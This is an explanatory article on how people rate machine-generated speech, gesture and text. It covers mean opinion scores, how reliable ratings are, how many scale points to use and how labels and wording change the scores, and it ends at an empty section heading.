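# Human ratings of generated speech, gesture and text: scale length, rating dimensions and reliability

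## How a judgement becomes a score

In human evaluation, people judge speech, gesture or text produced by machines, and researchers use those judgements to compare the systems. Usually each rater scores one clip or passage at a time on a short numbered scale, and the researchers average the scores. Automatic measures cost far less, but they have not replaced raters. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* that human judgement has to be the gold standard for gesture, because no automatic measure in recent checks correlated strongly with human opinion of the motion. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2025) also treats listening tests as the gold standard for synthetic speech.

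Suppose a team has built a text-to-speech system, A, and wants to know whether it sounds more natural than two rivals, B and C. The team picks 20 sentences, generates each one with all three systems, and adds recordings of a person reading the same sentences. That makes 80 clips, or stimuli. The human recordings count as a fourth system, but the team doesn't tell the listeners they are included. Eight listeners score every clip for naturalness, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), so each system gets 160 scores. The averages are 4.5 for the recordings, 4.1 for A, 3.9 for B and 3.2 for C, and the team reports that A sounds more natural than B.

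The numbers are invented, but the procedure is the usual one in speech synthesis as King describes it, and each step involves a choice that affects the result. The stimuli are short sentences, which keep listeners alert but make it hard to notice when a voice's accent or identity drifts. The recordings should score highest, but synthetic speech sometimes beats them. King attributes this mostly to careless preparation, such as cutting a sentence out of a longer reading so that its intonation sounds odd alone. The question is vague because experimenters rarely tell listeners what naturalness means, and listeners probably confuse it with audio quality. The response is coarse because a listener who places a clip between 3 and 4 has to pick one.

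Listeners who hear clips one at a time still compare each with the others they have heard, so A's score of 4.1 depends partly on the other clips in the test. King advises ignoring any comparison between average scores from different tests. The team can hope to defend only the order of the four systems within this test, and perhaps the size of the gaps between them.

### Response formats

The listeners above gave single-stimulus ratings, and the average of such ratings is the mean opinion score, or MOS. The format comes from telephone engineering, and the International Telecommunication Union's standard P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), is still in force. Speech synthesis researchers adopted the MOS as their standard measure of naturalness with the 2005 Blizzard Challenge, the first in a series of joint evaluations of text-to-speech systems. King,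 who has led those evaluations since 2007, considers the method no longer fit for purpose.

A second format puts several versions of the same clip on one page, each with a slider from 0 to 100. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) sets out the best-known form, MUSHRA ("multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"). Its slider has five equal bands, from bad to excellent. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and two deliberately muffled copies, called anchors, and the listener can switch between all of them at will. ITU notes that people often use the name for tests with no reference and no anchors.

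In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees or hears two stimuli and says which is better. Nagy and colleagues found several variants among 12 gesture papers that compared their system with another recent one. Besides ordinary MOS tests, the papers used forced choices between two clips, choices that allowed ties, five-point ratings of how strongly the rater preferred one clip, and rankings of several clips.

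### Likert items and Likert scales

Researchers, including King, often call the 1-to-5 rating a "5-point Likert scale", but strictly it is not one. A Likert scale, devised by the psychologist Rensis Likert in 1932 to measure attitudes, consists of several statements on one topic. Respondents mark how far they agree with each, and the researcher adds up the marks. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how studies of human-robot interaction use such scales, reserves the word "scale" for the whole set of statements. Each statement is an item, and the options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are a response format. A five-item Likert scale is therefore very different from one item with five options, though authors mix up the two descriptions. Only 3 of the 110 papers in the survey combined a properly designed scale with a proper statistical test.

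The team's naturalness question is a single item, with options that run from bad to excellent instead of from disagreement to agreement. A Likert scale for the same voices might sum listeners' agreement with four statements: the speaker sounds human, the rhythm is right, the voice is pleasant to follow, and the speaker seems to understand the words. Schrum and colleagues give two reasons for using several items. Errors in individual answers tend to average out, and several items can cover more sides of a complex quality than one can.

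Tests of generated output get some of the first benefit by averaging over raters instead, but this removes only the errors that differ from one rater to the next. If all raters misread the single question in the same way, adding more raters makes the average steadier but doesn't correct the misreading.

### Reliability and validity

That steady average would be reliable but not valid. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences and would recur if someone repeated the test. Scores are valid if they measure the quality they are named after.

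In the first GENEA Challenge, a joint evaluation of gesture-generation systems in 2020, raters watched a figure gesture while speech played and scored how appropriate the gestures were for the speech. The organisers included clips of a real person's motion taken from a different stretch of speech, and these scored higher for appropriateness than every synthetic system. Nagy and colleagues take this as a strong sign that lifelike motion earns high marks for appropriateness even when it has nothing to do with the words. The evaluation drew on 250 people, and a second panel of that size would probably have put the clips in much the same order. The scores were therefore very likely repeatable, even though they were poor evidence of how well the gestures fitted the speech.

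In the MUSHRA standard, reliability has a narrower meaning, which is how closely one listener's repeated ratings of the same item agree. By this definition, someone who rates everything 80 is perfectly reliable, so the ITU also asks for discrimination, the ability to perceive differences between items. Reliability as a share of variation requires both consistency and discrimination, because scores that never vary cannot separate one clip from another.

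### A model of one rating

To put a number on that share, one needs a model of where a rating comes from. Researchers in video quality proposed a simple one in 2014, according to the short history in Janowski, Nawała and colleagues (2019), in *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis*:

rating = true value of the stimulus + leniency of the rater + residual noise

Leniency (called subject bias in video research) is a rater's tendency to score everything a little high or low. Residual noise is the remaining error, including lapses of attention, dislike of one phrase, and rounding to a whole number. Suppose a clip has a true value of 3.6. A rater with a leniency of +0.6 and a residual of −0.2 gives it a 4. A stricter rater, with a leniency of −0.7 and a residual of +0.1, gives it a 3. Their average is 3.5, which is closer to the true value than either rating.

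Later versions model the noise in more detail. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) gives each rater an individual level of inconsistency, so an analyst can account for an erratic rater without discarding their ratings. The model also fixes the panel's average leniency at zero. A rule like this is necessary because an analyst cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a clip is good or the whole panel is generous.

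*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) assumes that the average of the votes approaches the true quality as the number of votes grows. In practice, the "true value" is therefore the score that an unlimited panel of similar raters would give under the same conditions, including any error the whole panel shares. For example, if lifelike motion raises everyone's appropriateness ratings, that increase is part of the true value.

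Now let k raters score each stimulus. Call the variance of the true values across the stimuli V_true, and the variance of leniency and residual noise together V_noise. Averaging k independent ratings leaves the true value as it was and divides the variance of the noise by k. The averages therefore vary across stimuli by V_true + V_noise / k, and the part of this that reflects real differences is

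reliability = V_true / (V_true + V_noise / k)

Pieper and Voran derive the square root of this expression by asking how well a perfect automatic predictor, one with access to the true values, could correlate with a set of mean opinion scores. They also give realistic values for the variances. In 18 tests of speech, images and video on the 1-to-5 scale, the variance of the votes for a single file averaged 0.64, ranging from 0.42 to 0.93 across tests. The variance of the mean opinion scores was between about 0.6 and 1.5.

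The table below gives the reliability for two sets of clips, both with V_noise at 0.64. The first set ranges from very poor to excellent, with V_true at 0.8. The second contains only clips of similar quality, with V_true at 0.08.

| Raters per clip (k) | V_noise / k | Reliability, V_true = 0.8 | Reliability, V_true = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
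| 16 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Eight raters are plenty for the mixed clips. For the similar clips, half the variation in their average scores is noise, and a reliability of 0.9 would take 72 raters per clip. The raters are no worse in the second case, but the clips differ less in quality. Reliability therefore depends on both the panel and the stimuli, and a figure from a test with a wide range of quality is a poor guide to the reliability of a comparison between three good systems. The 18 tests all have a wide range, since Pieper and Voran used only tests whose scores covered the whole scale. On these tests, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, which corresponds to reliabilities of about 0.74 to 0.98.

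The noise in the formula varies along the scale, because nobody can vote above 5 or below 1 and votes bunch up near the ends. In Pieper and Voran's proposed voting model, the variance is 1.0 for a clip with a true value of 3 and about 0.44 for one at 4.5. If the similar clips in the table were all excellent, eight raters would reach about 0.59 instead of 0.50.

The other refinement concerns leniency. In the team's test, the same eight listeners scored every clip, so a generous listener raised the scores of A and B equally and left the gap between them unchanged. The formula therefore overstates the uncertainty in comparisons from that test. It is appropriate when different people rate different clips, as often happens when researchers recruit raters online, and for any claim about the level of a score rather than a difference between scores.

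### Differences between people, differences between stimuli

Much of our knowledge about rating scales comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and most of that work concerns questionnaires about people. A researcher who gives 200 employees a job-satisfaction questionnaire wants to know which of them are satisfied, so the differences between respondents are the result.

In a listening test, the respondents are the measuring instrument. Suppose one listener rates three clips 5, 5 and 4, and another rates them 3, 3 and 2. The speech team's finding is that both listeners rated the third clip lowest. The team treats the two-point gap between the listeners as a difference in leniency, which belongs in V_noise, although a questionnaire researcher would treat that gap as the finding.

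Reliability can therefore refer to opposite parts of the data. Suppose a study reports that adding response options makes a questionnaire more reliable. The extra options may have helped respondents express stable differences between themselves, including a stable preference for high or low numbers. That would improve the questionnaire but would not help separate system A from system B. The extra options may instead have let people make finer judgements of whatever they were rating, in which case the result would also apply to clips. A reader has to check which variation the study counted as real before using its advice.

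A similar mistake is possible within the listening test, because the formula above applies to clips, while the team's claim is about systems. If all three systems mispronounce the same foreign place name and say the same greeting well, the clips will differ widely in quality and the ratings will be highly reliable, even if A and B are equally good. Giving every system the same 20 sentences, as the team did, keeps a hard sentence from counting against only one system. The chosen sentences may still happen to suit A better than B, and the team can reduce this effect of chance only by using more sentences, not by recruiting more listeners.

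## Five points, seven points or more

Part of the noise in a rating comes from rounding to the nearest point on the scale, and a scale with more points, such as seven or eleven, requires less rounding. Psychologists have studied scale length for a century, mostly with questionnaires, and still disagree about the best number of points. But most find that scales with two, three or four points are less reliable, and that the gains from adding points become small at around seven.

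### Where five and seven came from

The American psychologist Percival Symonds proposed in 1924 that seven response categories were best for agreement between raters. He based this number on how much reliability he was willing to lose by using a coarser scale. Pemberton's *A Technique For Determining the Optimum Rating Scale of Opinion Measures* quotes his limit as a drop from 0.91 to 0.90, or an equivalent drop, such as from 0.535 to 0.50. Symonds called this limit arbitrary, and a stricter one would have favoured a longer scale.

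In 1933, Pemberton applied the rule to 450 Californian students' opinions about proposed laws. Each student used a scale of five, seven, nine or eleven points and answered again two days later. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.75 with five points, 0.82 with seven, 0.79 with nine and 0.80 with eleven. Pemberton chose seven for this test but warned that other tests might need a different number.

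The best-known argument for seven points comes from Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which collected experiments where people identified one stimulus at a time from a known set. The stimuli differed in pitch, loudness, saltiness, size or another simple quality. Listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. Miller calculated that people can tell apart about 6.5 categories on average, with a range from 3 to 15 depending on the quality. He remarked that psychologists had long used seven-point scales by intuition, and that the pitch results supported this practice.

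Miller's limit is a weak argument against longer scales because it applies to stimuli that vary in only one respect, whereas synthetic voices vary in many. It also concerns what one person can report without error, and an average over many people can reflect finer distinctions than any of them could make alone. In one experiment Miller described, observers judged the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others only with the positions that occurred. The extra numbers neither increased nor reduced the amount of information in the observers' answers.

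The MOS has five points because telephone engineers gave listeners five words (bad, poor, fair, good and excellent) and numbered them from 1 to 5. Likert's attitude items of 1932 also had five options. By the 1990s, most rating scales in psychology had five or seven points.

### Preston and Colman's comparison

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, compared scales with 2 to 11 points and a 101-point scale. They asked 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each respondent rated five aspects of the service, such as its promptness, on all eleven scales, in a different random order. On the shorter scales they circled a number between "very poor" and "very good", and on the 101-point scale they wrote a number from 0 to 100. Of the 149 respondents, 129 filled in the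 same questionnaire again one to three weeks later.

In the table below, retest reliability is the correlation between ratings on the two occasions. Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) reflects how strongly the answers to the five questions correlate with each other. Criterion validity is the correlation between the combined answers and a separate rating of the shop's or restaurant's overall quality. The last two columns show respondents' ratings of the scales themselves, from 0 to 100.

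| Points | Retest reliability | Internal consistency | Criterion validity | Easy to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 78.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 81.4 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 82.0 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 81.3 | 63.4 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 82.3 | 69.0 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 81.5 | 68.8 |
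| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 81.0 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 76.7 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

Retest reliability was highest for the eight- and nine-point scales. The two-point scale was significantly less reliable than the scales with 6 to 10 points, and the three-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with 6 to 11. The four-point and 101-point scales were significantly less reliable than the eight- and nine-point scales. No other difference was significant, so the five-point scale did not differ significantly from any other, including the seven-point scale.

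Five-point and seven-point scales may still differ. A drop from 0.93 to 0.91 is more than twice the loss Symonds's rule allows. The significance test is also designed for correlations from different groups of people, but the same people supplied both, so the test is less likely to detect a small difference.

The evidence on validity is similar. The scales did not differ significantly in internal consistency or criterion validity. Preston and Colman also checked how well each scale separated respondents who were very satisfied overall from those who were very dissatisfied, and the only significant result was that the three-point scale did worse than the scales with 9 and 101 points. The differences were clearer when they correlated each answer with the respondent's total for the same aspect of service across all the scales. This correlation rose from 0.87 with two points to 0.95 with five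 and 0.97 with seven, and the scales with two, three and four points did significantly worse than all the longer ones.

Preston and Colman's respondents found the five-point scale easiest to use, the ten-point scale almost as easy, and the 101-point scale hardest. The shortest scales were the quickest to use, but respondents felt they could barely express themselves with two or three options. Preston and Colman recommended 7, 9 or 10 points and thought the popularity of five-point scales less justified. Their respondents' wish to express themselves supports that view better than their reliability results do.

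These reliabilities do not apply directly to a listening test, because some of the variation counted as real probably comes from respondents who consistently give higher ratings than others.

### Simulations and larger samples

Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, simulated pairs of raters who scored 200 cases on scales of 2 to 100 points. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates reliability from several raters' scores. Agreement rose steeply up to seven points and hardly at all after that. In one condition, where raters chose the same point 60% of the time, the coefficient was 0.54 with seven points and 0.59 with 100.

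The simulation kept the rate of exact agreement the same at every scale length, which favours long scales. Real raters who agree exactly 60% of the time on a seven-point scale would do so far less often on a 100-point scale. Even with this advantage, going from seven points to 100 added only 0.05. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated answers to 30 questions with two to nine options each and concluded that four to seven options were best.

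People may become less precise when they have more options to choose from. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated ratings with and without this effect. When the error in an answer stayed the same whatever the number of options, reliability rose and then levelled off somewhere between five and ten points. When the error grew with the number of options, reliability peaked at seven points if the growth was slow, five if it was moderate and four if it was fast. Sun and colleagues chose these growth rates themselves, so their result shows how a best length could arise, but finding that length requires data from real raters.

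The data on long scales conflict. Preston and Colman's respondents were less consistent with 101 points than with eight or nine, as one would expect if error grows with the number of points. In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,358 students to versions of a personality questionnaire with 2 to 11 options or a continuous line to mark. Measurement was less precise with two to five options than with six. Neither the line nor more than six options improved precision further, and it did not peak and then decline on longer scales.

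In the largest of these experiments, the longest scales were the most reliable. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave 3,434 Taiwanese pupils a questionnaire about six kinds of career interest. One group of 371 pupils answered on three scales, and their reliability, averaged over the six interests, was 0.72 with five points, 0.80 with seven and 0.83 with nine. The average stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 from 9 to 20 points, then rose to 0.87 with 101 points and 0.88 on a continuous line. Yang and colleagues estimated that the gains slow down at about 7.6 options. Different classes used the longest formats, so differences between pupils may explain some of the rise above 20 points. The way of answering may also matter, since these pupils moved an icon along a scale, while Preston and Colman's respondents had to think of a number.

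In 1971, however, Matell and Jacoby compared scales with 2 to 19 points and concluded that length affects neither reliability nor validity, and that two or three options may be enough. Preston and Colman's reliability results contradict this, but their criterion validities fit it fairly well. The number of questions may explain part of the disagreement. When Yang and colleagues simulated a questionnaire with 11 questions and 200 respondents, reliability rose from 0.81 with three options to 0.86 on a continuous line. With 61 questions, it rose only from 0.967 to 0.977. The errors from coarse answers average out over many questions, so a long questionnaire can be reliable with few options. Averaging over many raters has a similar effect.

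### Reliability that comes from response habits

In the simulation with 11 questions and 200 respondents, going from five to seven options raised reliability by 0.008. Among the 371 Taiwanese pupils, who answered ten questions on each interest, the longer scale raised it by 0.08. Finer rounding cannot easily explain a gain that large, so something else probably also made the pupils' answers more consistent on the longer scale.

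Raters' habits are one possible reason that longer scales produce more consistent answers. Some people prefer the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle, and a longer scale lets these habits affect the ratings more. Each person's habits are stable, so they raise consistency without making the ratings a better measure of the intended quality.

Hubatka, Cígler and Elek (2026), in *Spurious Reliability Increase?*, had 846 people answer a questionnaire about body height with two, six and ten response options. One item asks whether the respondent often has to avoid bumping into a low ceiling. The researchers could check the scores against people's real height. Two options gave less reliable scores than six or ten, but the scores were just as closely related to height.

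*Researching response-scale format effects in questionnaires* (Cígler, Ježek and Rečka, 2024), an earlier presentation on the same comparison, suggests a possible reason. The unexplained parts of the scores were more alike between the six- and ten-option versions than between either of them and the two-option version, which the researchers attribute to response style. *How do questionnaires measure?* (2026), a summary by the researchers' institute, INPSY, concludes that adding questions may improve a questionnaire more than adding options, since people answer yes-or-no questions faster.

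Other recent studies also examine reliability and validity separately. In the experiment by Simms and colleagues, the short scales were less precise, but their correlations with outside criteria did not follow the same pattern. *Brief Report: Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* (Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of a personality questionnaire in samples of 893 and 1,213 people. Cronbach's alpha was generally lower with fewer options, but the difference disappeared with a form of alpha meant for ordered categories. Validity did not change systematically with the number of options.

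There is evidence on the other side. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues in which people reported their feelings six times a day for two weeks, either on a seven-point scale or on a continuous line. Answers on the line correlated more strongly with measures of psychological problems. This may mean that the line is more valid, but if both measures were self-reports, the same response habits could have influenced both and raised the correlation.

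Such habits matter less in a listening test where the same people score every system, so extra scale points would probably give a speech team a benefit closer to the small effect of rounding than to the pupils' gain of 0.08.

### What extra points buy

The effect of rounding is easy to estimate. Spread K points evenly from 1 to 5, so that neighbouring points lie w = 4/(K − 1) apart. A listener whose impression falls between two points picks the nearer one, which creates an error somewhere between −w/2 and +w/2. If all errors in that range are equally likely, their variance is w²/12. With k raters per clip, the reliability of the average is then

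reliability = V_true / (V_true + (V_other + w²/12) / k)

where V_other is all the noise except rounding. The table uses invented but plausible values: V_true = 0.15, V_other = 0.85 and 12 raters.

| Points (K) | Spacing (w) | Rounding noise (w²/12) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.333 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.037 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 0.40 | 0.013 | 0.68 |
| Continuous | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

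Moving from three points to five noticeably improves reliability, which is consistent with the poor results for short scales in the experiments. Going beyond five adds little, because most of the noise comes from the listeners. With the original 12 raters, moving from five points to eleven would bring reliability to about 0.68, but so would keeping five points and adding a thirteenth rater.

The gain is even less certain if longer scales make people less consistent. In this example, an eleven-point scale would lose its whole advantage if V_other rose from 0.85 to 0.92.

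The example assumes fairly noisy raters. Its total noise on the five-point scale is 0.93, which matches the noisiest of the 18 tests that Pieper and Voran analysed. Rounding accounts for a larger share of the noise when raters agree more closely. At the 18 tests' average noise of 0.64, removing the rounding would help as much as adding about 15% more raters. In the least noisy test, at 0.42, it would help as much as adding about 25% more.

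### Where the rounding model fails

The formula divides the rounding noise by the number of raters, which is correct only if different raters round in different directions. Suppose listeners' impressions of two clips centre on 3.9 and 4.1. If the impressions have a standard deviation of 0.8, each clip gets mainly 3s, 4s and 5s. The two averages then differ by about 0.18, close to the true gap of 0.20.

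Now suppose the listeners agree closely about each clip, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Nearly everyone gives both clips a 4, and the averages differ by only 0.04. More listeners would not help, because they would round the same way. On a seven-point scale over the same range, these listeners would produce a gap of about 0.26, which is larger than the true gap because the boundary between two scale points happens to fall at 4.0. A much finer scale would come close to the true gap. Listeners usually disagree more than this, though, since a noise variance of 0.64 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.8.

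A more common problem in current speech synthesis is that ratings crowd at the top of the scale. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Towards Responsible Evaluation for Text-to-Speech* that as synthetic speech improves, mean opinion scores bunch near the maximum and no longer separate strong systems. They attribute this to the limited resolution of the five-point scale.

Adding points between the same two ends would not remove this ceiling effect. Suppose listeners' impressions of two clips centre on 4.6 and 4.8, again with a standard deviation of 0.8. On the five-point scale, every impression above 4.5 becomes a 5, and the gap between the average ratings shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13. With eleven points from 1 to 5, the gap is still 0.13, because listeners cannot go above 5 on either scale. If the impressions centred on 5.2 and 5.4, so that a typical listener would go past "excellent"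 if the scale allowed it, the five-point gap would be only 0.07. Scores near the top also vary less between listeners, which makes the averages more precise and offsets part of the loss.

Extra categories can help when people notice small faults that the existing categories don't let them report. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, which covers questionnaires for patients, describes a 2013 study of 3,919 adults with chronic conditions. With five levels per question instead of three, the share of people with the best possible result fell from 20.2% to 16.0%, and the answers distinguished better between patients. Listeners might similarly use an extra point near the top of a scale to report a slight flaw in a voice. If they hear no flaw in either of two systems, researchers need harder sentences or a different task to tell the systems apart.

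### Tests on generated output

Few researchers have compared scale lengths for rating generated output. Speech researchers have compared whole-point with half-point steps. For text, one group, Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), compared a five-point format with a yes-or-no format while designing a public ranking of text generators, in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*. They took 360 answers that T5-11B, a language model of the time, had written to questions from a standard test set. Three people judged each answer in each format, and the researchers repeated this on three different weekdays to see how much the model's overall score changed.

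The format made little difference. Scores were broadly stable from day to day in both formats, though the averages of five-point ratings were perhaps slightly steadier than the rest. How the judgements were spread across the answers mattered much more. With the same total number of judgements, Khashabi and colleagues got a noticeably steadier score when every answer was judged once than when a third of the answers were judged three times each. This fits the rounding example, where the choice between five points and eleven made no more difference than adding one rater.

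The experiment is a limited guide to scale length for two reasons. It involved only one system, so it measured how stable a score is, not how well each format distinguishes between systems. Raters also judged answers to questions, which are often either right or wrong. A yes-or-no format probably loses more information when the quality being rated comes in degrees, as naturalness does.

### Converting between five and seven points

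A team that moves from five points to seven may want to compare new scores with old ones. Multiplying the old scores by 7/5 doesn't align the two scales, because both start at 1 and the lowest old score would become 1.4.

Colman, Norris and Preston (1997), in *Comparing Rating Scales of Different Lengths*, derived a conversion from data. They asked 227 people to rate a shop, restaurant or public transport company on both scales, and fitted several kinds of equation to the answers. Curves did no better than straight lines, so they recommended this pair:

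seven-point score = 1.47 × five-point score − 0.40

five-point score = 0.68 × seven-point score + 0.27

A score of 4.1 on the five-point scale becomes 5.63 on the seven-point scale, and 3.9 becomes 5.33. The first equation is almost the same as 1.5 × score − 0.5, which stretches the five-point scale evenly so that 1 stays at 1 and 5 becomes 7. People in this experiment therefore used the two scales in nearly the same way, apart from the spacing of the points.

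The equations accounted for 84% of the variation in individual ratings. When Colman and colleagues applied them to ratings of a different aspect of service, the figure fell to about 76% in one direction and 75% in the other. A converted score is a rough guide to what one person would have answered. Averages should convert more accurately, because individual deviations partly cancel. However, the equations come from ratings of services and may not hold exactly for voices.

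Conversion also changes only the units. It cannot make scores from different tests comparable, because the other clips in each test influenced them too.

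## Labels, wording and the averaging of ratings

Two five-point scales can require different judgements if their labels differ. In a standard MOS test, a 3 means "fair". In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) tried several sets of labels on the same clips. A 3 meant "neither natural nor unnatural" in one set and "perceptible and slightly annoying" in another, where listeners judged distortion. A listener could reasonably give a clear but plainly artificial voice a 3 on the first scale, a 2 on the second and a 5 on the third.

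### What labels do

The end labels determine how good or bad a stimulus must be to get the top or bottom score. A voice may be "excellent" for reading out train times without being "completely natural", so it could get the top score under the first label but not the second. The middle label determines whether a 3 on a five-point scale is neutral or mildly positive. Labels also affect how far apart the points seem. The points look evenly spaced when only the ends are labelled, but when every point has a label, a listener may feel that "poor" is further from "fair" than "good" is from "excellent".

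Most evidence on labels comes from questionnaires. In *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010) randomly assigned 1,207 Dutch-speaking Belgian men to one of eight scale formats, with four, five, six or seven points and labels either on every point or only at the ends. Respondents rated 21 statements on unrelated topics, so that any general tendency to agree or to choose extreme answers would reflect habit more than opinion. They also rated pairs of opposing statements, such as "I love this brand" and "I find this a very bad brand".

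When every point on the scale had a label, people agreed more often, chose the end points less often and contradicted themselves less on statements with opposite meanings. Weijters and colleagues suggest that people are drawn to labelled points, and that labels explicitly expressing agreement strengthen their wish to be agreeable.

A neutral midpoint had similar effects. Respondents given five or seven points agreed with the statements more on balance, gave fewer extreme answers and contradicted themselves less than those given four or six. Weijters and colleagues explain the rise in agreement by saying that people with mixed feelings tend to answer negatively when they have to take a side. If listeners do the same, removing the midpoint would lower the ratings of a voice with a lovely tone and odd rhythm more than those of a voice that is mediocre throughout.

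These effects were large enough to mislead anyone who reports percentages. The share of respondents who said they would try or consider buying a product ranged from 22.6% to 60.6% across the formats. The range covers two different statements, so differences in format may not explain all of it.

It is less clear which labelling is more valid. In a second experiment, 226 British respondents rated how much they liked everyday activities on a five-point scale, and separately gave the percentage chance that they would do each one in the next two weeks. For all nine activities analysed, liking predicted intention better when only the ends of the liking scale had labels. But the percentage question also had labels only at its ends, which may explain part of the advantage. Weijters and colleagues recommend labelling only the ends in studies of how variables relate, and labelling every point in studies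 that report averages or percentages directly.

Speech teams report average ratings, which favours labelling every point on the scale, although their listeners rate a voice from bad to excellent rather than how much they agree with a statement. If all systems are rated in the same format, a general shift in the scores doesn't change their ranking. If listeners avoid the ends of the scale, however, the gap between a very good system and a good one would shrink.

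### Naturalness or quality, whole points or half points

Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck in the MOS pit*, surveyed papers from two speech conferences in 2021 and 2022. Most did not report the scale's labels, its increment (whether listeners could give half points) or the instructions, and these details varied among the papers that did. It was often unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. The distinction matters because, in the surveyed papers, recordings of real speech scored higher on average for quality than for naturalness.

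Kirkland and colleagues then ran several listening tests on the same stimuli, changing the rating increment and the instructions about what to rate. Both changes affected the scores of only some systems, which can widen or narrow the gaps between systems.

If synthetic voices also score higher for quality than for naturalness, a team that asks about quality and reports the result as naturalness could seem to beat a rival whose voice is just as good.

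Chiang and colleagues found that wording can also change the ranking. Four separate panels of nine American listeners rated 50 sentences, each spoken by three well-known text-to-speech systems and by a person. The first panel saw one-word labels such as "good". The second saw labels that described degrees of naturalness. The third rated distortion. The fourth saw the second panel's labels and was told to consider fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise.

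| Wording | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, one-word labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Naturalness, descriptive labels | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Naturalness, with a list of aspects | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

VITS's large lead in the third row does not mean the ratings are unreliable, since a voice can be free of distortion and still have poor intonation. The other rows are more worrying, because all three panels rated naturalness and VITS came first, second and last. However, the three systems were never more than 0.3 points apart in those rows, and VITS came last by only 0.01. With only nine listeners per panel, differences in taste could have produced some of these changes. The experiment shows that a close ranking may change with a new panel and new wording, but it cannot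 show how much each contributes.

*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) lists the question, the range of the scale and its increments among the details a paper must report at minimum, so reviewers now have grounds to ask for them. It also warns that authors often call a test "naturalness" when the question used other words.

### One phrase in the instructions

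Even when the question asks about naturalness, a few added words can change the answers. *Rating Naturalness in Speech Synthesis* (Dall, Yamagishi and King, 2014) used recordings of people, so no system's faults were involved. Some sentences came from unscripted conversations and others were read aloud. Three groups of 10 or 11 listeners rated how natural each sentence was. The instructions for the second group added "if you were having a conversation", and those for the third added "if somebody was reading aloud".

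A second experiment, with 30 new listeners, tested the sound and the words separately. A speaker reread her own conversational sentences a few days later, so each sentence had a spontaneous and a read version with the same words. The listeners also read written sentences and transcripts of conversation, and judged how natural each would be if someone spoke it. In each cell below, the first figure is for read or written material and the second is for spontaneous material.

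| Instruction | Different sentences, heard | Same sentences, heard | Different sentences, as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2.98 / 4.23 | 2.79 / 4.29 | 3.36 / 3.72 |
| Conversation | 2.62 / 4.04 | 2.99 / 4.09 | 2.73 / 3.81 |
| Reading aloud | 3.67 / 3.74 | 3.36 / 4.07 | 3.76 / 3.07 |

In the first experiment, the phrase about reading aloud nearly eliminated a gap of 1.25 points. Generous listeners would have raised both ratings in a cell, so their generosity cannot explain the change. With text, the same phrase reversed the order of the ratings. When the words were identical, spontaneous speech was rated higher under every instruction, so much of the phrase's effect seems to come from what people expect readers and talkers to say.

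For the second experiment, Dall and colleagues report that the instructions significantly changed the ratings of spontaneous speech but not those of read speech. Their averages suggest the opposite, since the rating of read speech changed by 0.57 and that of spontaneous speech by only 0.22. Whichever is right, the gap between the two kinds of speech narrowed under the reading instruction.

A team that wants a voice for audiobooks can use this effect by asking listeners how natural the voice sounds for reading aloud. If the question doesn't name a use, each listener will imagine their own, and the average will combine ratings for different uses.

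### The ordinal objection

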